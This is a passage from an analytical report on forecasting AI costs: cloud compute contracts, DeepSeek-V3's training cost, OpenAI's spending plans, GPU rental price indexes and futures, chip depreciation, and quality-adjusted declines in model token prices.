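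The price comes to $1.33 with the eight-year term and 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, but $6.52, almost five times as much, with the slow start and 3 kilowatts. The H200 figures above differ by less than 20%. Although this contract is one of the largest cloud contracts ever, the brief notice about 128 servers is a far better price anchor.

The price per gigawatt-year is more useful because we can calculate it without guessing about the chip, but it still can't be compared with every figure in dollars per gigawatt. Fortune reports that Stargate, the data-centre programme that includes the Oracle deal, had nearly 7 gigawatts planned and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. That is about $57 billion per gigawatt, against $67 billion for the Oracle contract (own arithmetic). These two figures aren't comparable because the investment pays for buildings and chips that the owner can keep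 using, while a cloud contract pays only for their use over a limited period.

The contract price may also include a charge for risk. OpenAI agreed to pay an average of $60 billion a year when its annual revenue was about $10 billion, according to TechSpot. A seller who doubts that the customer can pay has good reason to charge more. Long compute contracts are generally hard to value, according to the Hindustan Times, because the buyer or seller may no longer exist in a few years.

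### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a training cost of $5.576 million for its V3 model. DeepSeek estimated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

Nearly all of those hours, 2.664 million, went into pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 hours, and the final stage of training took 5,000. The whole run would take about 57 days on the cluster of 2,048 GPUs that DeepSeek used (own arithmetic).

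The technical report states that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The calculation also excludes salaries. In the final stage of training, DeepSeek transferred some abilities to V3 from one of its R1-series models, and the cost table has no entry for developing that model.

The GPU-hour figure is much more reliable than the dollar figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million from the size of the model and its training data. The hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure, but the dollars are only about half of DeepSeek's because the estimate implies a lower price of $1.16 an hour (own arithmetic). The close match in hours supports DeepSeek's account of the final training run, but it can't show how much computing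 DeepSeek used before that run.

The assumed $2 per GPU-hour was fairly reasonable. In September 2026, Shanghai Metals Market quoted an annual contract for an H800 server at 69,000 yuan a month, or about $1.77 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the same run would cost about $4.9 million (own arithmetic).

The $5.576 million figure became misleading when people used it as the cost of building a frontier model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares it with an estimated $50 to $100 million for GPT-4 and concludes that DeepSeek-V3 was far more cost-efficient. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with about $100 million for GPT-4o. These comparisons are valid only if both figures cover the same costs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists it as DeepSeek-V3's cost in a table of training efforts. A government that budgeted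 that amount for a national model would have no money left for the research that comes before the final training run.

Suppose a team uses three GPU-hours on experiments for every GPU-hour of the final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, computing costs $22.3 million in total, four times the published figure, excluding staff pay.

A better comparison uses GPU-hours on both sides. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Meta used about 11 times as many hours, and on better chips. The paper notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but if the numbers are right, the efficiency gain was large. The $5.576 million is therefore a good anchor for the rental cost of one final training run by a team that already knows how to do it.

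### Announced totals and actual spending

Companies also announce how much they plan to spend on compute over several years. These totals rarely work well for forecasting spending, and OpenAI's illustrate why.

In 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of capacity. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a compute spending target of about $600 billion through 2030. In July, Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported a rise to about $750 billion, citing one unnamed source. In September, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reported that a July presentation put the total at $856 billion.

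The last two of the three 2026 figures both date from July, and they may differ because of what they include. Mint's figure is for computing power, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes the $856 billion as covering computing resources and infrastructure. A forecaster who treated the three figures as a trend would find growth of 43% in seven months, or a doubling time of about 14 months (own arithmetic), but some of that growth may reflect the difference in what the figures include.

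A higher total doesn't always mean more computing. If rents rise by a quarter, a company must spend a quarter more to rent the same chips. Mint attributes the July increase to new agreements with cloud providers, but that doesn't show how much of it came from higher prices. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the increase was meant to give OpenAI's models an edge and that some people thought the company's investments were too large.

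The plan also depends on income that OpenAI doesn't have yet. The presentation projects $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, $856 billion of spending on compute and $262 billion of other spending, which leaves a gap of $278 billion. If revenue were 20% lower and spending stayed the same, the gap would be $446 billion (own arithmetic). Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028. OpenAI would then have to raise more money or scale back the plan.

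Dividing the total by the number of years doesn't give a usable yearly forecast. A total of $856 billion over five years averages $171 billion a year. If spending started at a hypothetical $50 billion in 2026 and grew by the same percentage each year, it would have to reach about $366 billion in 2030 to add up to the same total (own arithmetic). The average would be more than three times the 2026 figure and less than half the 2030 figure.

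Contracts are better evidence than plans. Moerdler added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and estimated that the company would spend $614 billion by 2030, 28% less than the figure in the presentation. The contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon alone are worth about $688 billion, so at least $74 billion of that must be spent after 2030 (own arithmetic). Moerdler expects yearly spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031.

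Even his estimate assumes that every contract goes ahead on schedule. Delays in building data centres, cancelled projects or changes in hardware orders could reduce or postpone the payments. OpenAI generally pays as capacity comes into use. Its contract with the cloud company CoreWeave is worth up to $22.4 billion but doesn't guarantee CoreWeave that amount.

To forecast a single year, it is better to split the total into separate commitments and estimate each one:

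expected spending in a year = sum of (probability of going ahead × payment due that year)

Suppose a company has a firm $40 billion contract over four years, an option to buy $30 billion of compute over three years, and an announced plan to spend another $100 billion over five years. Spread evenly, these come to $10 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion a year. If a forecaster gives these payments probabilities of 95%, 50% and 20%, expected spending next year is 9.5 + 5 + 4 = $18.5 billion. Counting all three in full gives $40 billion, more than twice as much (own arithmetic with invented numbers).

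## Forecasting GPU rental prices from an index

A rental index averages many prices for the same chip, so it is usually a better anchor for forecasting the market price than a single deal. But companies build their indexes differently, and the results can be far apart. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures for Nvidia's H100 chip in mid-October. An index of completed rentals was $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% higher (own arithmetic).

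### How an index turns many prices into one

Most index providers publish only an outline of their method. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) is more useful because it gives every rule, although it is a draft that the company's oversight body had not yet approved.

The index provider first chooses its price sources. CF Benchmarks collects advertised on-demand prices every hour from 15 companies and marketplaces. Most are neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips. It leaves out hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Advertised prices are easy to collect, but customers may pay a different price. Completed transactions show what customers paid, but most are private. A survey can cover private contracts if the people who signed them are willing to answer.

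The next step is normalisation, which converts every price to the same unit. CF Benchmarks uses dollars per hour for one H100 SXM GPU. It also removes duplicate listings of the same machine.

The provider then has to decide how much weight to give each price. CF Benchmarks weights every listing equally but caps each company at 25% of the total. Suppose one marketplace has 60 listings at $2 and four neoclouds have ten each at $3. A simple average gives $2.40. With the cap, the marketplace's share falls from 60% to 25%, and the index comes to $2.75, about 15% higher for the same listings (own arithmetic).

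Finally, the provider decides how to handle sudden price changes. CF Benchmarks doesn't smooth its index over time, but it temporarily drops any company whose average price moves more than 33% from its last accepted value. The company returns once its price is within 30% of the median of the others. This catches typing errors, but it can also delay the effect of a real price rise on the index. If a company goes from $2.50 to $3.50 while the median of the others stays at $2.60, CF Benchmarks leaves it out until the others start to catch up.

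SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a similar filter, and the firm also blends each new survey result into its index gradually. Such smoothing makes prices look less volatile than they are, so an error range calculated from a smoothed series will be too narrow.

### What the main indexes measure

Silicon Data, a New York firm, launched a daily H100 index in May 2025. In its announcement, the firm reported using 3.5 million prices from various rental platforms and adjusting them for differences between machines (Silicon Data, 2025). Its competitor Ornn uses only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry's *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Another firm, Compute Desk, explains in *What does a B300 cost?* that it publishes indexes of private transactions.

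SemiAnalysis has two measures of H100 rental prices. Its composite index combines prices from clouds of all sizes with survey results, and gives hyperscalers more weight. The other measure covers one-year contracts. It comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which the firm checks against real transactions (SemiAnalysis, *The Great GPU Shortage*, 2026).

| Index | What it measures | Provider's commercial interest |
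|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | On-demand prices, mainly at neoclouds | Sells data, and the exchange company CME Group owns shares in it |
| Ornn | Completed rentals at spot prices | Runs a marketplace for compute |
| Compute Desk | Private deals, by region and contract type | Supplies the reference prices for futures on an EU venue |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Spot and contract prices combined | Sells data |
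| SemiAnalysis one-year | Contracts negotiated for a year | Sells data and arranges some rentals |

The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* reports that several trading firms also own shares in Silicon Data. CME plans to use Silicon Data's index to settle its futures, so some firms that trade those futures may also own part of the company that calculates the index. This is a good reason to compare any index with one from a company that has different customers and owners, although such ownership is common in commodity markets and doesn't show that the index is biased.

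Neither Silicon Data nor Ornn can see the private contracts between the biggest companies, according to Semafor. They rely on spot prices from smaller neoclouds, which tend to be more volatile. Their indexes are therefore good anchors for forecasting what a start-up will pay next month, but much weaker ones for forecasting what OpenAI will pay under a five-year contract.

GPU rental prices can vary widely depending on what they cover. H100 prices of $0.94 and $7.40 an hour could both be accurate in 2026. The second may be for a whole eight-GPU server, which would be about $0.93 per GPU.

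If both figures are for one GPU, the rental terms could explain the gap. The median advertised price is $3.53, but interruptible capacity, which the provider may take back at any time, is cheaper. AIMultiple puts the discount at about 46% for most recent chips in November 2026, which would lower the price to about $1.90. If a small marketplace seller then charged half the usual rate, the price would be $0.95. A hyperscaler that charged twice the median would ask $7.06 (own arithmetic, with the halving and doubling assumed).

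### What happened to prices

Renting an H100 cost $8 an hour at the height of the chip shortage in early 2024, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The price fell below $2 in late 2025 and had risen to $2.77 by early October 2026, when the newer B200 cost $5.86 an hour. SemiAnalysis' two measures track the H100's price in more detail.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contracts, middle half of prices |
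|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65 to $3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50 to $3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90 to $2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80 to $2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45 to $1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50 to $2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00 to $2.70 |
| November 2026 | $2.82 | Not published |

The size of the fall depends on the measure. From early 2024 to late 2025, the price dropped by at least 75% on Al Bayan's figures. By October 2025, it had dropped 51% in the composite index and 39% at the midpoint of the one-year range (own arithmetic). Customers with one-year contracts never paid close to $8, so they had much less to gain when the shortage eased.

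Between October 2025 and March 2026, the midpoint for one-year contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.84. One likely reason is that providers usually fix their on-demand prices and let the share of rented chips rise or fall, as SemiAnalysis explains. On-demand H100s had sold out by February although their listed price had hardly moved, so a forecaster watching only that price would have missed the shortage.

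By October 2026, rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, compared with 35% for the older H100, according to figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz based on Ornn's data and Asianet Newsable reported. Much of the B200's increase came in the spring. The investor Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. His figures for the price gap between the B200 and H200 imply that the H200 rose from $2.03 to $3.15 over the same period (own arithmetic).

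For the H100, the current price is a much firmer anchor than any of the growth rates, because the providers agree fairly well on the price in autumn 2026 but not on how much it has changed. Ornn's data show a 35% rise since January. In August, Silicon Data's chief executive put the rise at about 20%, according to The Next Web. The SemiAnalysis composite was the same in November as in January. An index at $2.75 would have started the year at about $2.04 if it had risen 35%, or $2.29 if it had risen 20% (own arithmetic).

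In May, for example, Semafor reported that Ornn's H100 price had risen 63% in a month. Five more months at that pace would have multiplied the price by 11.5 (my calculation).

Most of the latest figures still show rental prices rising. In the week to 28 November, prices rose for the B200 (by 4.7%), H100 and H200 but fell 5.7% for the B300, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026). In Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*, an executive at the Indian cloud provider Neysa says that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts face increases of 50% to 70%. Applying those increases to SemiAnalysis' midpoint of about $1.73 a year earlier gives $2.59 to $2.93 (own arithmetic). That is close to the on-demand price, but the 50% to 70% range comes from a seller, and Indian prices may have started from a different level.

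In early December, the price-reporting agency Platts also began publishing daily US prices for four Nvidia chips. Its parent, S&P Global Energy, lists separate prices for on-demand and interruptible rental. According to Interfax's *Платts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*, Platts averages data from neoclouds and plans to add forward prices later. The series is too new to use for estimating drift.

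### Why rents rose

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to a surge in demand and a supply problem. Coding agents, image and video generation, and freely downloadable models all needed more computing. Meanwhile, memory prices rose sharply, with some contract prices heading for four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

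AI companies also renewed their contracts for older chips, so fewer H100s came back onto the market. By spring 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

Tunguz adds that jumps in the B200 price coincided with major model releases. This is weaker evidence, because companies released models so often that many jumps would have fallen near a release anyway. The memory shortage and the advance bookings are more useful to a forecaster, since both show how long supply might take to recover.

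### How a trend forecast failed

In October 2025, a forecaster predicting the March 2026 price of a one-year H100 contract had two obvious choices: extrapolate the decline since early 2024 or assume no change.

Al Bayan's figures give a fall from $8 to about $2 over roughly 21 months. Continuing at that rate for five months from $1.70 gives:

1.70 × (2/8)^(5/21) = $1.22

But this calculation mixes contract types, because the drift comes from short-term rents and the anchor is the price of a one-year contract. SemiAnalysis' midpoints for one-year contracts fell much more slowly, from $2.80 in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, which gives a forecast of $1.50.

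| Forecast for March 2026 | Price | Error against $2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in short-term rents continues | $1.22 | 48% too low |
| Fall in one-year contracts continues | $1.50 | 36% too low |
| No change | $1.70 | 28% too low |

By my calculations, using matching contracts removed part of the error, and assuming prices would not change removed more of it. None of the three forecasts correctly predicted the direction of the price change.

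A 95% error range around the trend forecast would still have missed the actual price by a wide margin. One-year prices from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 give six quarterly changes, with a standard deviation of about 7%. From these, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a range of $1.15 to $1.96 around the $1.50 forecast (own arithmetic). The range was so narrow because the data covered a period of steady decline and included no shortage like the one that followed.

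It makes sense for a forecast made now to include both the decline and the rise. From early 2024 to the first quarter of 2026, the one-year price typically moved about 11% a quarter, up or down. This gives a standard deviation of 22% over four quarters. Farmer and Lafond's tests suggest doubling the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 31%.

If the central forecast is no change from Silicon Data's October 2026 price of $2.77, an 80% range for October 2027 is about $1.80 to $4.27 (own arithmetic). The true range is probably wider, because the volatility estimate is based on contract prices, and on-demand prices in these indexes tend to move more. No change is a reasonable central forecast because the price has recently moved strongly in both directions, so the data don't support an upward or downward trend.

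### Forward prices from contracts of different lengths

Contracts of different lengths contain information about future prices. A customer can rent a chip for two years, or rent it for one year and find another contract afterwards. If the two options cost the same overall, then:

second-year price = 2 × two-year price − one-year price

Suppose a one-year contract costs $2.35 an hour and a two-year contract costs $2.25. The implied price for the second year is 2 × 2.25 − 2.35 = $2.15. Allowing for interest at 10% a year lowers it only to $2.14 (own arithmetic with an invented two-year price). Repeating the calculation for longer contracts gives a forward curve, a list of implied prices by date. Silicon Data (2026) launched one in April that covers the next 36 months.

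One-year contract prices for the B200 rose 22% between May and November 2026, and two-year prices rose 14%. If the two prices were equal in May, at 100, they were 122 and 114 in November. By the same method, the implied second-year price is 2 × 114 − 122 = 106, a rise of only 6% (own arithmetic). That would mean the market expected most of the increase to be temporary.

But a forward price reflects aversion to risk as well as expectations. An owner with loans to repay may accept $2.30 for next year while expecting a market price of $2.50, to be sure of the income. A buyer who can't risk running out of chips may pay $2.70 while expecting the same market price. The difference between the forward price and the expected price is called a risk premium, and nobody can observe it directly.

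The premium that buyers pay for certainty may be large in this market. Silicon Data found that long contracts sometimes cost more than on-demand rental, and concluded that buyers cared more about securing capacity than about saving money. The Next Web reported that the price curve sloped upward in August for much the same reason. Someone who treated that curve as a plain forecast would have expected prices to rise, although part of the slope was this premium.

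The calculation also doubles any error in the two-year price. If that price is $0.10 too high, the implied second-year price is $0.20 too high. The middle half of one-year H100 contract prices in March spanned $0.70, so an implied price can easily be wrong by more than the change a forecaster hopes to detect.

### Compute futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. Frequent trading would give forecasters a forward price without the need to work one out from private contracts. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out terms for an H100 contract and a B200 contract:

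- Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or about one month on one chip.
- The price is in dollars per GPU-hour, and a change of one cent is worth $7.30.
- Settlement is in cash, so nobody receives any computing.
- CME would list contracts for 36 consecutive months.

CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains that both contracts would follow Silicon Data's indexes of on-demand prices outside the hyperscalers. Suppose a developer needs 100 H100s for a month and buys 100 contracts at $2.80 per GPU-hour. If the index rises to $3.20, the developer receives $0.40 × 73,000 GPU-hours = $29,200. But if the developer's supplier has raised its price by $0.60, the extra rent is $43,800, and the contracts cover only two thirds of it (own arithmetic with invented prices). Forecasts based on the futures price have the same mismatch, because that price reflects the expected index, not any particular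 supplier's rent.

CME planned to begin trading GPU futures on 5 October 2026, but the launch did not happen. In August, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had asked for public comment on compute derivatives. Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026) notes that exchanges may list only contracts whose settlement price comes from a sufficiently liquid market. The CFTC questioned whether compute was standardised and widely traded enough. In September, Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval in time.

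The CFTC's review of CME's compute futures runs to 8 January 2027. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive complained about the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the CFTC received more than 100 responses to its request. ICE, another exchange company, plans futures based on Ornn's index.

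An EU-regulated venue authorised in Cyprus announced on 3 December 2026 that its compute futures were available to approved professional traders. The futures settle in cash against Compute Desk's indexes. A new market may have so few trades that one large order can move the price. Before using a futures price as an anchor, a forecaster should check how many contracts traded that day and how far apart the buy and sell offers were.

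### Does a chip lose a sixth of its value every year?

Companies that own chips often assume straight-line depreciation, which spreads the purchase cost evenly over a fixed life. With a six-year life, a chip loses a sixth of its original value each year. This is an accounting rule, and rents need not follow it.

SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 prices provide a simple test of the rule that rent falls in a straight line to zero over six years. Starting in April 2023 from $3.05, the midpoint for the first half of that year, the rule gives $1.76 for mid-October 2025, close to the actual midpoint of $1.70. For mid-March 2026 it gives $1.55, but the actual price was $2.35, or 52% higher (own arithmetic).

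Andreessen Horowitz found the same pattern across every chip it tracked, with rents 9% to 143% higher than six-year straight-line depreciation would imply, according to Asianet Newsable. These percentages depend on the date from which the firm measured depreciation. That date must have been before January 2026, because the H200's 160% rise since then would alone have exceeded the top of the range.

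As another test, Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median asking price of $246,000 for a refurbished eight-GPU H100 server and $324,438 for a new one. The refurbished server costs 76% as much, about what we would expect after 1.5 years of straight-line depreciation (own arithmetic). Many H100s are older than that, so they seem to have held their value well. But these are asking prices, and the age of the refurbished servers is unclear.

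The 2026 data show that six years has not been too generous an assumption for the H100 so far. They don't show that old chips will keep earning this much, because a shortage of new chips also raises the rent on old ones. A B200 rents for $5.86 an hour, 2.1 times the H100's $2.77. If the B200 does three times as much work on a given task, an H100 is worth only $1.95 an hour to a customer who can get either chip. Once B200s are easy to rent, the H100's price would have to fall by about 30% to compete for that work, and by more if the B200 also gets cheaper (own arithmetic, using the assumed threefold speed).

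## Forecasting the price of AI output at constant quality

Most companies that use AI access a model over the internet and pay its provider for every token the model reads or writes, rather than renting chips. How their bill changes will depend largely on whether they keep using the same model.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* quotes a comparison from 30 July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the same index score, 51, and cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. GPT-5.4's price had not changed, so customers had to switch models to pay 92% less per token for about the same capability (own arithmetic).

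Only part of that saving came from a new model's launch. Willison (2026) noted the same day that OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%, which implies earlier prices of $1 and $6. Luna's launch had lowered the price of this level of capability by a factor of 2.5, and the cut lowered it by a further factor of 5 (own arithmetic).

### Three measures of the same prices

Suppose a market has two models in January, and a third arrives before December.

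| Model | Capability | January price | December price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $4.00 | $3.60 |
| B | 2 | $8.00 | $7.20 |
| C | 3 | Not on sale | $6.00 |

A matched-model index compares each model only with itself:

change in log price = average of log(new price / old price), over models on sale at both dates

A and B both became 10% cheaper, so the index falls 10%. C isn't counted because it has no January price, although it is better and cheaper than B.

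A hedonic index uses regression to separate the effect of quality from the effect of time:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ_t + error

β is how much a unit of capability adds to the log price. δ_t is the price level at date t for a model of fixed capability, and the change in δ_t is the index. For the five prices in the table, β is 0.343. The average log price fell by 0.051 between the two dates, while average capability rose from 1.5 to 2, a gain that the regression values at 0.343 × 0.5 = 0.171. The index therefore falls by 0.051 + 0.171 = 0.222 in logs, or 20%.

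The third measure is the lowest price of any model that reaches a fixed score:

threshold price = minimum price among models with a score of at least s

The numbers in this example are invented, and the arithmetic is our own. For a capability of 2, the cheapest choice was B at $8 in January and C at $6 in December, a fall of 25%. For a capability of 1, the cheapest choice was A in both months, and its price fell only 10%. For a capability of 3, there was no January price.

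All three results are correct. The matched-model index tracks the prices customers pay if they never switch models, and the threshold price tracks what they pay if they always switch to the cheapest adequate model. The hedonic index tracks quality-adjusted prices across all models on sale.

### A hedonic index for AI

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies the matched-model and hedonic methods to the same market. The data include 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, with most prices recovered from archived web pages, and 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Each price is a weighted average for three input tokens to one output token. At that ratio, GPT-5.4 costs $5.63 per million tokens and Luna costs 45 cents (own arithmetic).

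To measure quality, Zhu fits a capability scale much like the index of Ho and colleagues. Ten benchmarks with enough scores from both before and after July 2024 link older and newer models. Zhu then runs the regression on 13 months of prices at a time, so that the value of capability can change. It changed a lot. When Zhu treats the capability estimates as exact, β falls from 1.24 in the earliest window to 0.63 in the latest.

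From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in logs). The hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89 in logs).

All of the extra decline came from models becoming more capable at about the same price. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months, and in the regression that gain is equivalent to a fall in log price of 0.58 a year. The hedonic rate is therefore 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year.

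The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. Models already on sale barely changed in price in those months. The hedonic index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Its monthly changes over that period add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28.

This makes 0.51 a poor drift for a forecast. Starting the window one month later, in February 2025, lowers it to 0.43. Zhu says that a rate from such a window "supports no forecast" of later months. A forecaster who needs a number for 2027 has to decide whether 2025 or early 2026 is the better guide, which can't be determined from the index. Rising GPU rents in early 2026 may have discouraged providers from cutting prices, but Zhu doesn't test this explanation.

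OpenAI cut Luna's price at the end of the period, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks. The flat spell may therefore be over. Zhu's August figures can't show whether it is, because they come from live web pages that list many models missing from the archive. An earlier version of the paper included August and gave a decline of 0.73 a year. Zhu later replaced that figure because the August drop mostly came from the change of source. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero.

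Zhu's index also gives every listing the same weight, regardless of how many people use it. An 80% cut to the price of even a very popular model, as one of July's 295 listings, would lower the matched-model index by only about 0.5% (own arithmetic). Zhu could check the effect of weights for only 56 models, using 2025 data from the marketplace OpenRouter. For these models, a hedonic index fell by 1.94 log points a year with equal weights and by 3.07 when weighted by tokens used, which means prices fell by factors of about 7 and 21 a year (own arithmetic). The sample is small and the intervals are wide, but prices may well have fallen faster for heavily used models than for the market as a whole.

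### How six benchmarks change the rate

A hedonic index requires a measure of how far apart models are in capability, as well as which is better. Zhu looked for signs that newer models had seen benchmark questions during training, which would inflate their scores. Nine of the ten linking benchmarks had enough data for the test, and six of those looked suspect. The results are consistent with contamination but don't prove it, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

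Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998), but it did change the rate of price decline. The table gives yearly log declines with 95% intervals. A negative number means the price rose.

| Treatment of error in the capability estimates | All ten benchmarks | Without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the calculation with 20 plausible values for each model | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
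| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Zhu chose the treatment in the top row before seeing the results. It tends to understate the link between capability and price, because it draws the plausible values without using price information. The bottom row doesn't account for measurement error. Zhu doesn't claim to know which of the three treatments is right.

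The bottom row shows most clearly why the benchmarks matter so much. One standard deviation of capability typically adds 1.00 to the log price when all ten benchmarks are included, but only 0.48 without the six suspect ones. Models on sale gained about 1.5 standard deviations in both cases.

The central estimates run from 0.34 to 0.89, or price declines of 29% to 59% a year (own arithmetic). Even the lowest is nearly five times the matched-model rate. We can therefore be fairly confident that prices fell faster at constant quality than for the same model, but the rate is very uncertain. The estimates in the top row are too noisy to establish that the drop from 0.51 to 0.34 is real.

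### The cheapest model that reaches a score

Threshold studies find much faster declines. In a 2025 Epoch AI analysis of six benchmarks, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines came from the most recent year of data, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the analysis covers April 2023 to March 2025.

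An older case from the same data illustrates the method. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the MMLU knowledge test, and in November 2021 it was the cheapest model to score that high, at $60 per million tokens. OpenAI lowered that price to $20 in September 2022. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68.0% at $2 per million tokens. The lowest price for matching GPT-3's score therefore fell thirtyfold in under 16 months, without counting GPT-3.5 Turbo's extra 24 points as a further improvement (own arithmetic).

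PYMNTS cites a similar calculation from Stanford's AI Index. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or by a factor of about 19 a year (own arithmetic).

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, finds a narrower range, with the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

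*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the most recent estimate, which comes from a report for Epoch AI by Emberson and Roodman. The report measures the full cost of answering a question, including both the number of tokens a model uses and their price. For each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, it identifies the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. The annual factor was 7 to 10 on the game-based tests and 16 to 19 on mathematics.

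In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 to $0.0004 with Luna. This is a 725-fold drop in just under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year (own arithmetic), far faster than their average. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the 75% is on a scale where guessing scores zero, so it means 81.25% correct answers. Roodman and Bye's start date of 31 January 2025 looks wrong, because OpenAI released o3-mini that day and o3 in April. If the starting model was o3, the drop took about 15 months.

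The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first achieves that score, and by 32% a quarter two years later. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, but Emberson and Roodman don't test this. According to Pplware, the slowdown appears in only three of the five benchmarks. It still matters for a forecast, because a fall of 66% a quarter cuts the cost by a factor of 75 in a year, while a fall of 32% cuts it by a factor of 4.7.

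### Why the estimates are so far apart

The table puts the main results on one scale. Each factor is the number by which the price is divided in a year.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | A token from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | A token at constant capability, across all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
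| Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues | A token from the cheapest model at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| *The Price of Progress* | A fixed level of benchmark performance | Up to 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman and Bye, on Emberson and Roodman | An answer from the cheapest model at a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13 |

The choice between tracking the whole market and tracking the cheapest model can't be the main reason Zhu's hedonic results show slower price declines than other threshold estimates. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability. Among models better than the median of January 2025, the lowest price fell by 0.46 a year in logs, a factor of 1.6. For the top quarter, it fell by 0.84, a factor of 2.3 (own arithmetic for both factors). These rates are close to Zhu's hedonic results and far below every other threshold estimate.

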